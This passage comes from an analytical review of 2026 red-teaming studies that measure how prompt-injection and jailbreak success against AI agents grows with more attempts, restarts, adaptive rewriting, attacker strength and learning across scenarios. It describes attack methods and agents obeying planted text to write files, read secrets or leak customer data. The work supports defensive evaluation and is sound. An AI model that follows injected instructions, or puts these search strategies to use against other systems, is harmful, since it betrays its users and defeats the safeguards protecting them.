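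The ledger doesn't record the number of refusals or the number of messages each search sent. A crash, a connection error or an archive that stopped growing would also produce a row of zeros. When a different 90-second search made no tool calls, the researchers listed three possible causes. The archive might have filled with states that the program never revisited, the agent might have refused everything from the start, or conflicting priorities might have kept the program from selecting any state. They wrote that telling these apart would require the archive's size over time, the number of selections and expansion attempts, and the refusal rate at each step. The same measurements would be needed to explain the runtime experiment's result, which they nevertheless attributed to refusals.

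Even if refusals were the cause, we could learn little about indirect injection from the result, because the agent would have been refusing suspicious messages from a simulated user. In a real indirect injection, the user asks for something ordinary, such as installing a package according to its instructions. The agent has no reason to refuse, so it reads the poisoned file.

The number of tool calls explains the study's results much better than running time does. The two guarded 150-second runs in the table used the same seed, but one made 16 tool calls and found no verified attack while the other made 411 and found six, so a 150-second run could involve almost no testing or a great deal of it. The ledger gives separate tool-call counts for 18 runs. None of the 11 runs with 16 calls or fewer produced a verified attack, while five of the other seven, which each had at least 40 calls, did.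 This doesn't prove that more tool calls cause more attacks, since a harmful action is itself a tool call and an agent that obeys planted text may go on to make more of them.

Chance is also hard to rule out, because each length was run only once. A single run that finds nothing is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any success probability up to 95%. In a separate experiment described below, 100 searches of 60 seconds each, without the guardrail, found 54 verified attacks. If attacks arrived independently at that rate, the three runtime searches, which lasted 230 seconds in total, would find about two attacks on average and none about 13% of the time. The real chance of finding none is probably higher, because the attacks tended to cluster in a few runs.

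### How much results varied between seeds

Bhatt and colleagues did measure the effect of chance elsewhere. They ran 90-second searches with five seeds for each of the two signatures and counted findings:

| Signature | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools-only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full-intent | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The full-intent signature has the higher mean only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both signatures average exactly 1.75 findings. The researchers rightly concluded that a comparison based on one seed is unreliable, and this is the best-supported result in the study. It also undermines most of the other results, because every experiment except this one and the large ensemble test used only seed 42.

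The paper describes the variation as eightfold, which matches the ratio of 16 to 2 between two signatures at one seed. Seed 42's 16 findings are about 3.5 times the full-intent mean. The lowest result is zero, so a ratio to it is undefined.

The suggestion that averages settle after three or four seeds is weaker still, because it depends on the order of the seeds. In the paper's order, the running mean for full-intent is 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3 and then 4.6, which looks like convergence. In the reverse order, it is 2, 3, 2.3 and 1.8 before jumping to 4.6. The paper acknowledges that the estimate rests on a single ordering and has no confidence intervals.

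Fixing the seed did not make runs repeatable. Three 60-second searches with the same settings and seed gave 7, 0 and 0 findings. The seed controls the search program's random choices, but the team sampled GPT-4o-mini's replies at temperature 0.7, which makes them vary between calls. Some of what the team calls seed variance is probably variation in the model's replies.

### Rewards, targeted messages and combinations

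The study also tested reward shaping, which gives the search extra points for signs of progress so that it returns to promising states more often. A new state earned 10 points, getting past the guardrail 20, and a verified attack 100, with further bonuses for severe ones.

With the full-intent signature, adding these rewards cut findings from 16 to 1 and tool calls from 84 to 7. With rewards as the only enhancement, findings rose from 2 to 18 and tool calls from 4 to 136. None of the four runs produced a verified attack. The researchers concluded that rewards are harmful in every context, either stopping exploration early or multiplying false alarms. But the two changes went in opposite directions, and all four runs used the seed that gave unusually high findings with one signature, so random variation could account for both. Neither search found an attack without rewards, so the experiment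 couldn't have shown rewards reducing the number of attacks.

A 90-second search using messages aimed at particular dangerous tools produced 13 findings and one verified attack. In the runtime experiment, targeted searches of 120 seconds produced 2 findings without the guardrail and 3 with it. The 90-second search made 70 tool calls, while each 120-second search made 10.

A 90-second run combining the full signature, rewards and targeted messages produced no findings and no tool calls, so the researchers advise against combining enhancements. Yet the enhanced agent in the first table, which they describe as using "full optimization", produced 26 findings and five verified attacks in 180 seconds. If that phrase means all three enhancements, the same search found nothing in 90 seconds but achieved one of the study's best results in 180. The paper never compares these two runs. The comparison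 would support longer searches only as weakly as the runtime experiment counts against them, because each length again has only one run.

### Disagreements between the tables

Several of the study's figures conflict. The ledger lists the search with six verified attacks as lasting 150 seconds and producing 10 findings, but a table comparing testing methods lists it as lasting 90 seconds and producing 12. A 90-second search with the full-intent signature and seed 42 produced 16 findings in one experiment, but what appears to be the same configuration, labeled "intent hashing only", produced 4 in another. The text gives a total of 13 verified attacks, but the ledger's rows add up to 17. The lower total leaves out one attack from the targeted messages and three from a group of short searches.

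Bhatt and colleagues also say in their abstract that reward shaping caused exploration to collapse "in 94% of runs", but the 94% is the drop from 16 findings to 1 in a single pair of runs.

The claim that simple signatures work better has a similar weakness. It rests on six attacks found with the tools-only signature and none with the more complex signatures, but the search conditions differed. According to the ledger, the tools-only search had 150 seconds and a guardrail, while the full-intent search that found no attacks had 90 seconds and no guardrail. Conditions matched in the five-seed experiment, but the ledger doesn't list attack counts for it.

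### One long search or many short ones

The study's most useful evidence about time comes from comparing one long search with several shorter ones. A simple agent that searched for 180 seconds found nothing. Three simple 60-second searches, with the same total agent-time, produced 7 findings and 3 verified attacks. Another group of three used different strategies and produced 16 findings and 2 verified attacks. One of those attacks caused an unwanted write, and the other read a secret file.

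In each group, a single search made all the verified attacks without help from the others. This suggests a simpler explanation than the one given by Bhatt and colleagues, who attribute the result to diversity and argue that simple agents fail alone but succeed in a group. The 180-second search made no tool calls, so it failed before it could benefit from its extra time.

Restarting can help because it gives a stalled search another chance. Suppose two-thirds of searches stall immediately and never recover, roughly as in the group that gave 7, 0 and 0 findings. A single search would fail at least 67% of the time however long it ran, while three independent searches would all stall only 30% of the time. The two-thirds figure is only an illustration because there were so few runs. Restarts would also not help a search that needs more than 60 seconds to reach its first attack.

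A larger experiment ran up to 100 searches of 60 seconds, each with its own seed and with at most 20 running at once. The totals for searches without the guardrail were:

| Searches | Total agent-time | Wall-clock time | Kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 seconds (20 minutes) | 1 minute | 4 |
| 100 | 6,000 seconds (100 minutes) | 5 minutes | 4 |

The number of verified attacks rose from 10 to 54 as the number of searches reached 100, but the number of kinds of attack never exceeded four. One passage seems to place the count of 10 at about 20 searches, and another places it at 50. If 20 is right, attacks accumulated at a steady rate of about one for every two minutes of agent-time. Independent restarts should produce a steady rate, since each new search has the same chance of success as the last.

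The extra 80 minutes of agent-time produced more attacks against GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that refusals had not made further time useless, but it produced no new kinds of attack. This matches the earlier calculation, in which successes keep growing after a search has found every kind of weakness. However, the number of kinds may have stopped growing partly because of the detector's labels. The study mentions only five for verified attacks, covering shell commands, remote code, unwanted writes, secret files and email. With so few possible labels, a search soon runs out of new ones, and two attacks that exploit different weaknesses count as the same kind if both end in an unwanted write.

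With the guardrail on, the number of attacks found reached 27 after 50 searches, equivalent to 50 minutes of agent-time, and then levelled off. All 27 were unwanted writes. The researchers say the guardrail blocked the other kinds, but their run that found six attacks also used the guardrail, and those six included two attacks through shell commands and two through remote code execution.

### Longer limits for agents that hunt software flaws

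*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the effect of extra time from the effect of another try. It tested AI agents on a related task, finding security flaws in web applications rather than in other language models. In these flaws, a normal operation breaks the application's own rules, for example when a user with read-only access creates a login token for an administrator.

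Six systems each attempted every flaw twice, once with access only to the running application and once with its source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. No system succeeded on 69 of the 132 flaws. The researchers chose ten of these 69, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 160 planned attempts, eight succeeded, 131 failed, and the model providers' safeguards blocked 21, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra.

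Five of the eight successes came within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, so the higher limits cannot explain them. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for four of the eight, and systems from the first round account for the other four. Since only three successes needed the higher limits, at least one first-round system must have succeeded, on another try within the old limits, on a flaw it had missed before. When Yang and colleagues repeated 20 attempts from their experiments, five of the ten original successes turned into failures. They had deliberately included those reversals in the sample, so half is not an estimate of how often this happens.

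The remaining three successes suggest that extra time helped, but less per minute. In the first 20 minutes, 5 of the 139 attempts that ran succeeded, or 3.6%. In the next 40 minutes, 3 of the remaining 134 succeeded, or about 1.1% per 20 minutes. The counts are small, and one would also expect a decline if the easier flaws were found first.

The failed attempts also differ from the empty Go-Explore runs because their logs record what the agents were doing. GPT-5.6 Sol spent a full hour and $27.62 on one application, testing ideas about password resets and two-factor authentication that were unrelated to the flaw. On another, Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls while cycling through guesses about past vulnerabilities. In these cases, extra time prolonged a misdirected search. Yang and colleagues also counted blocked attempts separately, so GPT-6 Astra's 20 refusals were not counted as failed searches.

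Retesting ten flaws under the longer limits could have cost up to $8,000, slightly more than the $7,920 maximum for testing all 132 under the original limits.

### What a decisive runtime experiment would need

A conclusive version of the runtime experiment wouldn't need separate runs for each length. If the search program doesn't use its time limit to plan, its first 20 seconds are the same whether it will stop at 20 seconds or at ten minutes. One set of long runs with a timestamp on every success would then give the result for every shorter limit. Sixty ten-minute searches, each with its own seed and all with the same settings, would take half an hour with 20 running at once. Suppose 40 of them had no success in the first minute and none in the next nine. The chance that a search with no success in its first minute succeeds in the next nine would then be below about 7%, with 95% confidence,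 which would be evidence against running longer, at least up to ten minutes.

The log should also record what happened on each attempt. The agent might refuse before calling a tool, use tools without reaching the planted text, read the text and ignore it, or obey it. If refusals limit the search, refusals before any tool call should be the most common outcome throughout. If the archive has stalled, the program should keep returning to the same few states. If the program crashed, the number of attempts would drop sharply.

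Two controls would make an empty result easier to trust. Running the same program against gpt-oss-20b, or another target known to be vulnerable, would confirm that the program works. Giving GPT-4o-mini ordinary requests that require it to open the planted files would show whether it resists the planted instructions or only refuses the messages that lead to them. Every apparent attack would also need to be replayed without the planted instruction.

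Finally, each ten-minute search needs a matching group of ten one-minute searches, to separate the benefit of continuing from the benefit of restarting. The 100 short searches by Bhatt and colleagues show that attacks accumulate over restarts, but nobody ran a single 100-minute search to see whether it would find a fifth kind of attack.

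## Experiments that vary the number of attack attempts

The Go-Explore study measured its budget in seconds, while five other studies from 2026 counted attack attempts. In most of those five, attacks succeeded in many more scenarios with extra attempts. In one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios but 320 attempts in only 66.

### A swarm with 320 attempts per scenario

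Kurakin, Karande and colleagues ran that test at Google DeepMind and published it in November 2026 as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios from a set of 249 simulated tools. In each scenario, the user's task and the attacker's goal belong to unrelated domains. For example, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record certain vital signs in a health tracker. The attacker's goals are harmless, so the test measures whether the target follows planted instructions rather than whether it recognises danger.

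The planted text is in the result of the last tool call that the user's task requires. Each attempt covers only the target's next reply, so it takes much less compute than an attempt on AgentDojo, where the agent works through a whole task. The attempt succeeds if the target calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. A partly correct call earns a partial score, which the search can use to improve later attempts.

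The attackers are 16 copies of one language model in eight teams of two, and each team starts with a strategy from a list. Each copy writes candidate texts, tests up to 20 of them and receives a score for each. The copies can look up the best candidates so far and leave notes for one another. The search stops at the first success or after 320 attempts.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker model, the share of scenarios still unbroken was:

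| Target | After 150 attempts | After 320 attempts | Broken later, of those unbroken at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% | 21 of 87 (24%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% | 25 of 31 (81%) |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% | 2 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% | 0 of 1 |

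A team that stopped after 150 attempts would have counted a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's scenarios as safe, although another 170 attempts with the same search would have broken most of that third.

The constant-chance formula fits these results well. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, 34% of scenarios survived 150 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 0.34 raised to the power 320/150, or 10%, should survive 320 attempts, which matches the measured figure. The same calculation gives 8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, against a measured 6%, and 74% for Gemini 4 Argon, against a measured 66%.

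This is surprising, because differences in difficulty between scenarios should flatten the curve. A Beta distribution with α = 1, fitted to the result at 150 attempts, would leave 19% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's scenarios unbroken at 320. Perhaps the scenarios were about equally hard, since one procedure generated them all. Or the attacks may have improved enough to offset the greater difficulty of the scenarios that remained. Each of the 16 copies had made only about nine attempts by the 150th overall, so later attempts had much more feedback to draw on. Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios seem to have been broken faster in the second part of the search, but with 13 broken in the first part and 21 in the second, the difference could be chance.

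### Weaker attackers and shared strategies

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the attacker model. Against Gemini 4 Argon, three weaker attackers (Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash) broke no scenarios within 150 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon broke 13% of them when attacking a copy of itself.

Each weaker attacker had failed 15,000 times in total. If those failures were independent, the rule of three would put each attacker's success rate below 0.02% per attempt. But a better attacker broke 13 of the same 100 scenarios with no more attempts, so the tight limit on the weaker attackers gave almost no information about stronger ones.

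The other targets followed a similar pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% to 77% of scenarios against the three weaker attackers and in 34% against the strongest. In another comparison, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios. That comparison also lists Argon's resistance to attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash as 99.1%, while the main comparison lists it as 100%, so Flash may have succeeded in a very small share of scenarios rather than none.

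Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the search records that the strongest attacker focused on promising ideas sooner and fitted its planted requests more closely to the user's task. Feedback also made a difference. Within the same 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios when it could read only the target's replies, but broke 8% when it could also read the target's reasoning.

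The most striking result came from the list of strategies. After a success, the program can compare the winning text with the list and add a new strategy if nothing on it matches. Later scenarios then benefit from what worked in earlier ones. The researchers tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and measured the share of scenarios unbroken after 150 attempts:

| Strategy list | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
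|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance, then fixed | 73% | 34% |
| Empty throughout | 91% | 35% |
| Empty at first, updated after successes | 61% | 5% |

When the stronger attacker carried lessons from one scenario to the next, the share of scenarios that resisted it fell from 35% to 5%. With the prepared, fixed list, the same attacker still failed on 10% of scenarios after 320 attempts, so learning across scenarios helped it more than doubling the attempts per scenario did.

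The number of attempts per scenario therefore understates this search's budget. By the 50th scenario, the search could draw on lessons from up to 15,680 earlier attempts (320 in each of 49 scenarios). The prepared list also took uncounted compute to build, because the researchers made it by running the evaluation repeatedly against an older Gemini model. The list helped the weaker attacker a great deal but hardly helped the stronger one.

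Learning across scenarios also makes the result harder to interpret statistically, because the scenarios are no longer independent trials. Running them in a different order might give a different figure. Under Kaur's rule for adaptive searches, all 100 scenarios would count as a single run.

### Rewriting injections found on real websites

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents in *BrowseSafe++*, an October 2026 study from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities. They used injections mostly copied from live websites, placed them in rewritten copies of the pages, and gave each of seven targets 1,024 tasks.

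The first attempt uses the original injection. If it fails, one language model reviews what the agent did and another rewrites the injection. An archive groups the candidate injections by strategy and by which part of the attacker's goal they failed to achieve. The program favours groups that came close to achieving the goal and, like Go-Explore, gives a bonus to those it has tried less often. The search ends at the first success or after 64 attempts.

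| Target | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Within 64, goals that change data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

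The last column is the most relevant to tool-using agents. In most tasks, the attacker only wanted to change the agent's written answer, which was easier than getting the agent to change files, messages or other data.

Success on the first attempt poorly predicted success within 64 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the original injections more often than GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2 did, yet it was the hardest target to break within 64 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success as the first, the success rate within 64 attempts would be 73% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 32% for Kimi K2. The measured rates were 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% for Kimi K2.

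The jump from the first column to the second combines the effects of rewriting the injection and of making more attempts. Sending the original injection 64 times would separate these effects, but the study only compares one unchanged attempt with up to 64 adaptive ones.

The table below shows intermediate results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with and without a detector that screens each page and blocks those that appear to contain an injection. The rate is the average chance of success per attempt since the previous measurement, among tasks not yet broken.

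| Attempts | Success, no detector | Rate | Success, with detector | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 19% | 60.4% | 12% |
| 16 | not given | | 69.6% | 3.3% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 84.2% | 1.3% |

If each attempt had a constant 4% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded on only 28% of tasks within eight attempts, compared with the measured 79%. Rewriting the attacks therefore seems to have raised the chance of success sharply at first. The chance then dropped, probably because the remaining tasks were harder.

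The detector's apparent value also depends on the number of attempts. It lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points at eight attempts but by only 9 at 64. Attacks succeeded by the 64th attempt on nearly half of the tasks where the protected agent had withstood the first 16. The detector also blocked 7% of harmless pages.

### The average number of attempts before a success

Instead of a curve, a study can report how long successful attacks took. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, used a search that labels each failed attempt as partly successful, detected or ignored. A language model then rewrites the text, using the label and the history of earlier attempts. On 248 cases from InjecAgent, the results were:

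| Target | Cases broken | Mean number of iterations to first success |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 86 (35%) | 6.21 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 150 (60%) | 3.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 162 (65%) | 2.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 237 (96%) | 1.62 |

The counts appear to include data thefts in which the agent collected the information but never sent it. Requiring both steps lowers MiniMax-M2.7's figure from 60% to 45%.

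Harder targets took longer here, but the mean excludes every case in which the attack never succeeded, so it can hide large differences in resistance. Suppose a search stops after ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the search succeeds 65% of the time, and successful searches take 4.6 attempts on average. If the chance is 1%, the search succeeds less than 10% of the time, yet successful searches take only 5.4 attempts on average. *BrowseSafe++* instead counts each failure as 64 attempts, which gives Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a mean of 9.7 without the detector and 17.0 with it. This method includes the failures but makes the mean depend on the chosen limit.

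In the same study's tests on AgentDojo, the ranking was reversed. GLM-5.1 had the lowest mean number of rewrites, at 2.13, although the search succeeded in only 17.5% of its cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest, at 2.47, although the search succeeded in 47.8%. These means cover only the successes that needed a rewrite, and around 70% of all successes on AgentDojo came from the first text.

Extra attempts helped more when the search began with a better-disguised text. On Qwen3.5-27B, rewriting a plain instruction led to a directly harmful action in 18% of cases. A single attempt with a better-disguised opening text did so in 24%, and rewriting from that text did so in 67%.

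*IterInject* also tests Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running on the model MiniMax-M2.1 with all tool calls approved automatically. For each of nine goals, the researchers ran 39 searches, each starting from a different text and lasting up to ten iterations. Only 46 of the 351 searches (13%) succeeded, but together they achieved five of the nine goals. Of these successes, 33 were for the easiest goal, making the agent repeat a phrase.

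### New scenarios instead of repeated attempts

A search can also use its budget to try new scenarios. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for innocent user requests that lead an agent to cause harm by combining tools from several services. In one case, the agent summarises a billing dispute and posts the customer's details in a chat channel shared with an outside company. Planted instructions are only one of twelve possible causes of harm in this study, so it provides limited evidence about indirect prompt injection.

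The researchers at Meta compared their method, X-AgentRed, with two earlier ones, STAC and TRACE. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four targets, 1,000 in total. X-AgentRed found 192 harmful scenarios, STAC 105 and TRACE 27, and X-AgentRed was ahead at every budget measured. But each method ran only once per target, and the researchers did not equalise the number of calls to the target.

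X-AgentRed ran five rounds, with 33, 48, 32, 38 and 41 successes. The total rose at a roughly steady pace because each attempt was a new scenario, so the search did not run out of easy scenarios.

Learning from earlier rounds had a modest effect. Variations on successful scenarios caused harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for scenarios sampled at random. Repaired versions of scenarios that had got stuck succeeded 15.5% of the time. The 192 successes used 190 different planned sequences of tools, though Jung and colleagues point out that different sequences can share the same weakness.

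Each scenario also contained several tries. If the first request did no harm, the program sent follow-up messages adapted to the agent's answers. Judges found evidence of harm from the first message in 1.1% of scenarios and over the whole exchange in 19.2%. They read the full exchange before deciding, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure what the follow-ups added, but counting each scenario as one attempt clearly leaves out some of the repeated tries.

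### Are repeated attempts independent?

The basic formula for success within *k* attempts assumes that attempts are independent. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested this assumption on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. They asked the model to summarise documents containing an instruction to call a harmless tool. The instructions came in six styles, and the model received each prompt twice.

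The outcomes were close to independent, with a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 would mean full independence. The best style worked in about 12 of 24 trials. If attempts were independent and each had exactly a 50% chance of success, the success rate would be 87.5% within three attempts and 99.9% within ten. The study reports 86.1% and 99.6%.

These figures are slightly lower because they allow for uncertainty about the 50%. The Beta formula given earlier can account for this if its distribution represents uncertainty about one success rate after 24 trials, instead of variation in rates between scenarios. If every rate is assumed equally likely at the start, 12 successes and 12 failures give α = β = 13, and the formula produces exactly 86.1% and 99.6%. An attacker who only resends one prompt would succeed less often, 93.6% of the time within ten attempts, because some prompts work less often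 than others.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers calculated these results from single attempts instead of measuring ten attempts in a row. With only two responses per prompt, the check could also miss some kinds of dependence. The researchers did not keep the raw log, so nobody can recheck the result. The result also applies only to fixed texts. The early jump in *BrowseSafe++* shows how far an adaptive search can depart from the constant-chance formula.

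Differences between tasks matter even when the attack text is fixed. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 13 tasks on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, with a warning in its prompt and markers around untrusted text as defenses. From the success rate on each task, they calculated overall success of 44% with one attempt, 52% with three and 60% with ten. If each attempt had a 44% chance on every task, overall success would have been 82% with three attempts and nearly 100% with ten, but attacks succeeded easily on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

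Attack success stayed at 8% with one, three or ten attempts under a stricter defence, in which a separate program checked every tool call against what the user's task allowed. The attack worked every time on one of the 13 tasks, where it put a false statement into a report that the agent was allowed to write, and never worked on the other 12. This matches the earlier formula for scenarios that never break, with π = 12/13.

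### Missing curves and missing safeguards

Few of these studies publish a complete discovery curve. The swarm study gives two points for each target. *BrowseSafe++* gives the first and last points for all seven targets but intermediate points for only one. *IterInject* gives means, and Aljumaily and colleagues give three calculated points. X-AgentRed's cumulative plot is the most complete, but it counts new scenarios rather than repeated attempts on the same ones.

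The swarm study, *BrowseSafe++* and *IterInject* also stop work on a scenario after the first success. This saves money, but it doesn't show how often the successful text would work again. A text that works once in 300 tries and one that works every time both count as one broken scenario, although the second is much more useful to an attacker. Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each text six times. Stopping early also means the exact formula for smaller budgets can't be used, because it needs the number of successes among a fixed number of attempts.

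Many of the highest success rates came from agents without outside safeguards. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs around its Gemini models, except in a smaller test on AgentDojo. In that test, a swarm using GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. With the defences off, GLM-5.3 broke about 90% of the study's own scenarios on the same target within 150 attempts. The scenarios and budgets also differed, so the defences may explain only part of the gap.

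*IterInject* offers a closer comparison, in which four optional AgentDojo defences reduced the attack's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 47.8% to between 0.4% and 18.8%. The most effective defence was a filter on the tools the agent could call. A curve measured without such defences shows how well the model itself resists attacks, but it may greatly overstate the risk to users of a product that has them.

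### Why longer running times did not help

Bhatt and colleagues found that longer searches made no difference, but this does not necessarily contradict the swarm study. Their agent made only two tool calls across all three searches, so it could have read planted text at most twice, whereas the target in the swarm study reads it on every attempt.

Two attempts reveal little, even about a vulnerable agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the original injections 4% of the time, and at that rate two independent attempts would both fail about 92% of the time. Yet attacks on the same agent succeeded on 94% of tasks within 64 attempts. Its curve would also have looked flat if the measurements had stopped after two attempts.

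The Go-Explore search also kept the planted text fixed, so more time could not improve it. In contrast, the steep early rise in *BrowseSafe++* came while a language model was rewriting the injections after each failure.

Extra attempts can be useless when the attacker model is too weak to learn from them. The three weaker Gemini attackers made no progress against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts per scenario. Kurakin and colleagues also ran an attack from Prompt Siren, an open-source toolkit, on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attack succeeded in two, and changing its turn limit did not seem to help.

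## How a budget is divided and how strong the attacker is

Two searches that make the same number of attempts can find very different numbers of weaknesses, depending in large part on how each divides its attempts between new texts and revisions of old ones. The attacker model also matters, and training it may have taken far more compute than the search itself.

### Four ways to spend the same attempts

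Suppose a program can make 100 attempts against an agent. It can send one text 100 times, which helps only because the agent's replies vary. It can restart each time, having the attacker model write a new text without any record of earlier failures. It can refine, giving the attacker model the result of the last attempt and having it revise the text. Or it can test only ten texts, trying each on ten tasks to find one that works on many of them.

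Whether to restart or refine depends on how the chance of success changes during a run. Suppose the first attempt has a 20% chance of success, the second 10% and the third 5%, each assuming that the earlier ones failed. One run of three attempts then succeeds 32% of the time, while three fresh starts of one attempt each succeed 49% of the time. With the chances in the opposite order, the single run still succeeds 32% of the time, but the three fresh starts succeed only 14% of the time. If the chance stays constant, the two approaches succeed equally often.

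A falling success rate across a whole test set does not by itself justify restarts, because the attacker may have already broken the easy scenarios. A fair test would compare restarting with continuing the same attempt on the same scenarios.

### How a search chooses which text to revise

TAP, the tree search that Hofer and colleagues used, starts from three separate conversations with the attacker model and stops after five levels. At each level it keeps only the eight best-scoring texts and permanently discards the rest, so one unlucky reply can eliminate a good idea.

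AGENTFUZZER, the fuzzing program by Wang and colleagues that was later renamed AgentVigil, keeps its old texts available. It records which text came from which in a tree, and chooses the next one to revise with a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use. The rule, called UCB1, adds a bonus for texts that the program has rarely chosen. In its standard form,

priority = average score + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

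where *N* is the total number of visits so far and *n* is the number of visits to this text. After 30 visits in total, a text with a score of 0.6 and 20 visits has a priority of about 1.2. A text with a score of 0.3 and only two visits has a priority of about 2.1, so the program revises the weaker text next. After each test, it also adds a visit to every ancestor of the new text, which gradually lowers the bonus for the whole branch.

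When Wang and colleagues replaced their scoring and selection rules with random choice, the search improved much more slowly. But the starting texts raised the success rate more than the search did. On AgentDojo, with an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini, the benchmark's hand-written attacks succeeded on 38% of tasks, the researchers' own starting texts on 63%, and the texts produced by ten rounds of search on 71%. On a benchmark of web-browsing agents, the corresponding figures were 36%, 54% and 70%, so there the search added nearly as much as the starting texts.

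The attacks found by the search were also specific to the target model. The texts developed against o3-mini succeeded on 3% of the same AgentDojo tasks when used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 12% for the hand-written attacks. A team testing several agents can't assume that a search against one covers the rest.

### Refining an attack or starting again

The most direct comparison of refinement with restarts comes from chat jailbreaks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their automated attacks, the attacker model had up to ten turns to rewrite a harmful request. After each turn, it received feedback on whether the text had passed the filter and whether the target had given a harmful answer. The researchers ran 20 such searches for each of 100 requests.

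To estimate what restarts would have achieved, they looked only at the first turns. If *M* of the 20 searches succeeded on the first turn, then *T* independent first turns should succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *M*/20)ᵀ.

Averaged over the requests, this was higher than the measured success of the adaptive searches at every turn count above one. It remained higher after the team improved the attacker model's instructions, which raised first-turn success from 20% to 26%. The team therefore used single-turn attacks for its main results.

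If anything, the formula underestimates how often restarts succeed. A request with a true first-turn success rate of 2% often has no first-turn successes in 20 searches, and the formula then predicts that restarts will never succeed. For such a request, the formula predicts on average about a 15% chance of success in ten attempts, when the correct figure is 18%. Refinement also tends to use more tokens than restarting, because the attacker model has to process its earlier attempts.

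In a further test, the attacker model also saw three randomly chosen successes and failures from other searches. The adaptive searches then did better than independent repeats, but Kramár and colleagues called the margin negligible and did not think it justified the extra cost.

In these results, first drafts succeeded against the target about a fifth of the time. Restarts are much less useful when first drafts almost never work. In the *BrowseSafe++* experiments, for example, attack success rose steeply once a language model began rewriting the original injections. But those experiments didn't test several independent first rewrites, so they can't separate the effect of refinement from that of fresh drafts.

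Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that successful jailbreaks tend to come early in a tree search. The study tested 7,826 harmful requests on Anthropic's chat models. On Claude Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first of three steps, as did 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. These proportions are approximate because a panel of five judge models confirmed different totals, 393 and 685 successes respectively.

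Franco concludes that deeper iteration brings diminishing returns. On Fable 5, the first step broke 3.2% of the requests, and each of the next two broke about 1.5% of those still unbroken, on average, even though the later steps could try more texts, up to 12 each. But some decline was inevitable because the easiest requests break first, and the study did not compare further steps with restarts on the surviving requests. The three-step limit also leaves open whether a longer search would eventually find a better approach. A second method, which allowed up to 12 rounds of revision, also had most of its successes against Claude Opus 4.8 in the first two rounds.

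A single attempt can do much worse than a search, even when the search tends to succeed early. A one-shot method, which rephrased each request persuasively, succeeded on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5, compared with 5.02% for the tree search. Against Fable 5.1, the figures were closer, at 7.63% and 8.75%. Part of the tree search's advantage on Fable 5 was present at the first step, which in the standard algorithm comes before any feedback from the target, so the advantage may come from different instructions or more candidates as well as from refinement.

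### One text for one task or for many

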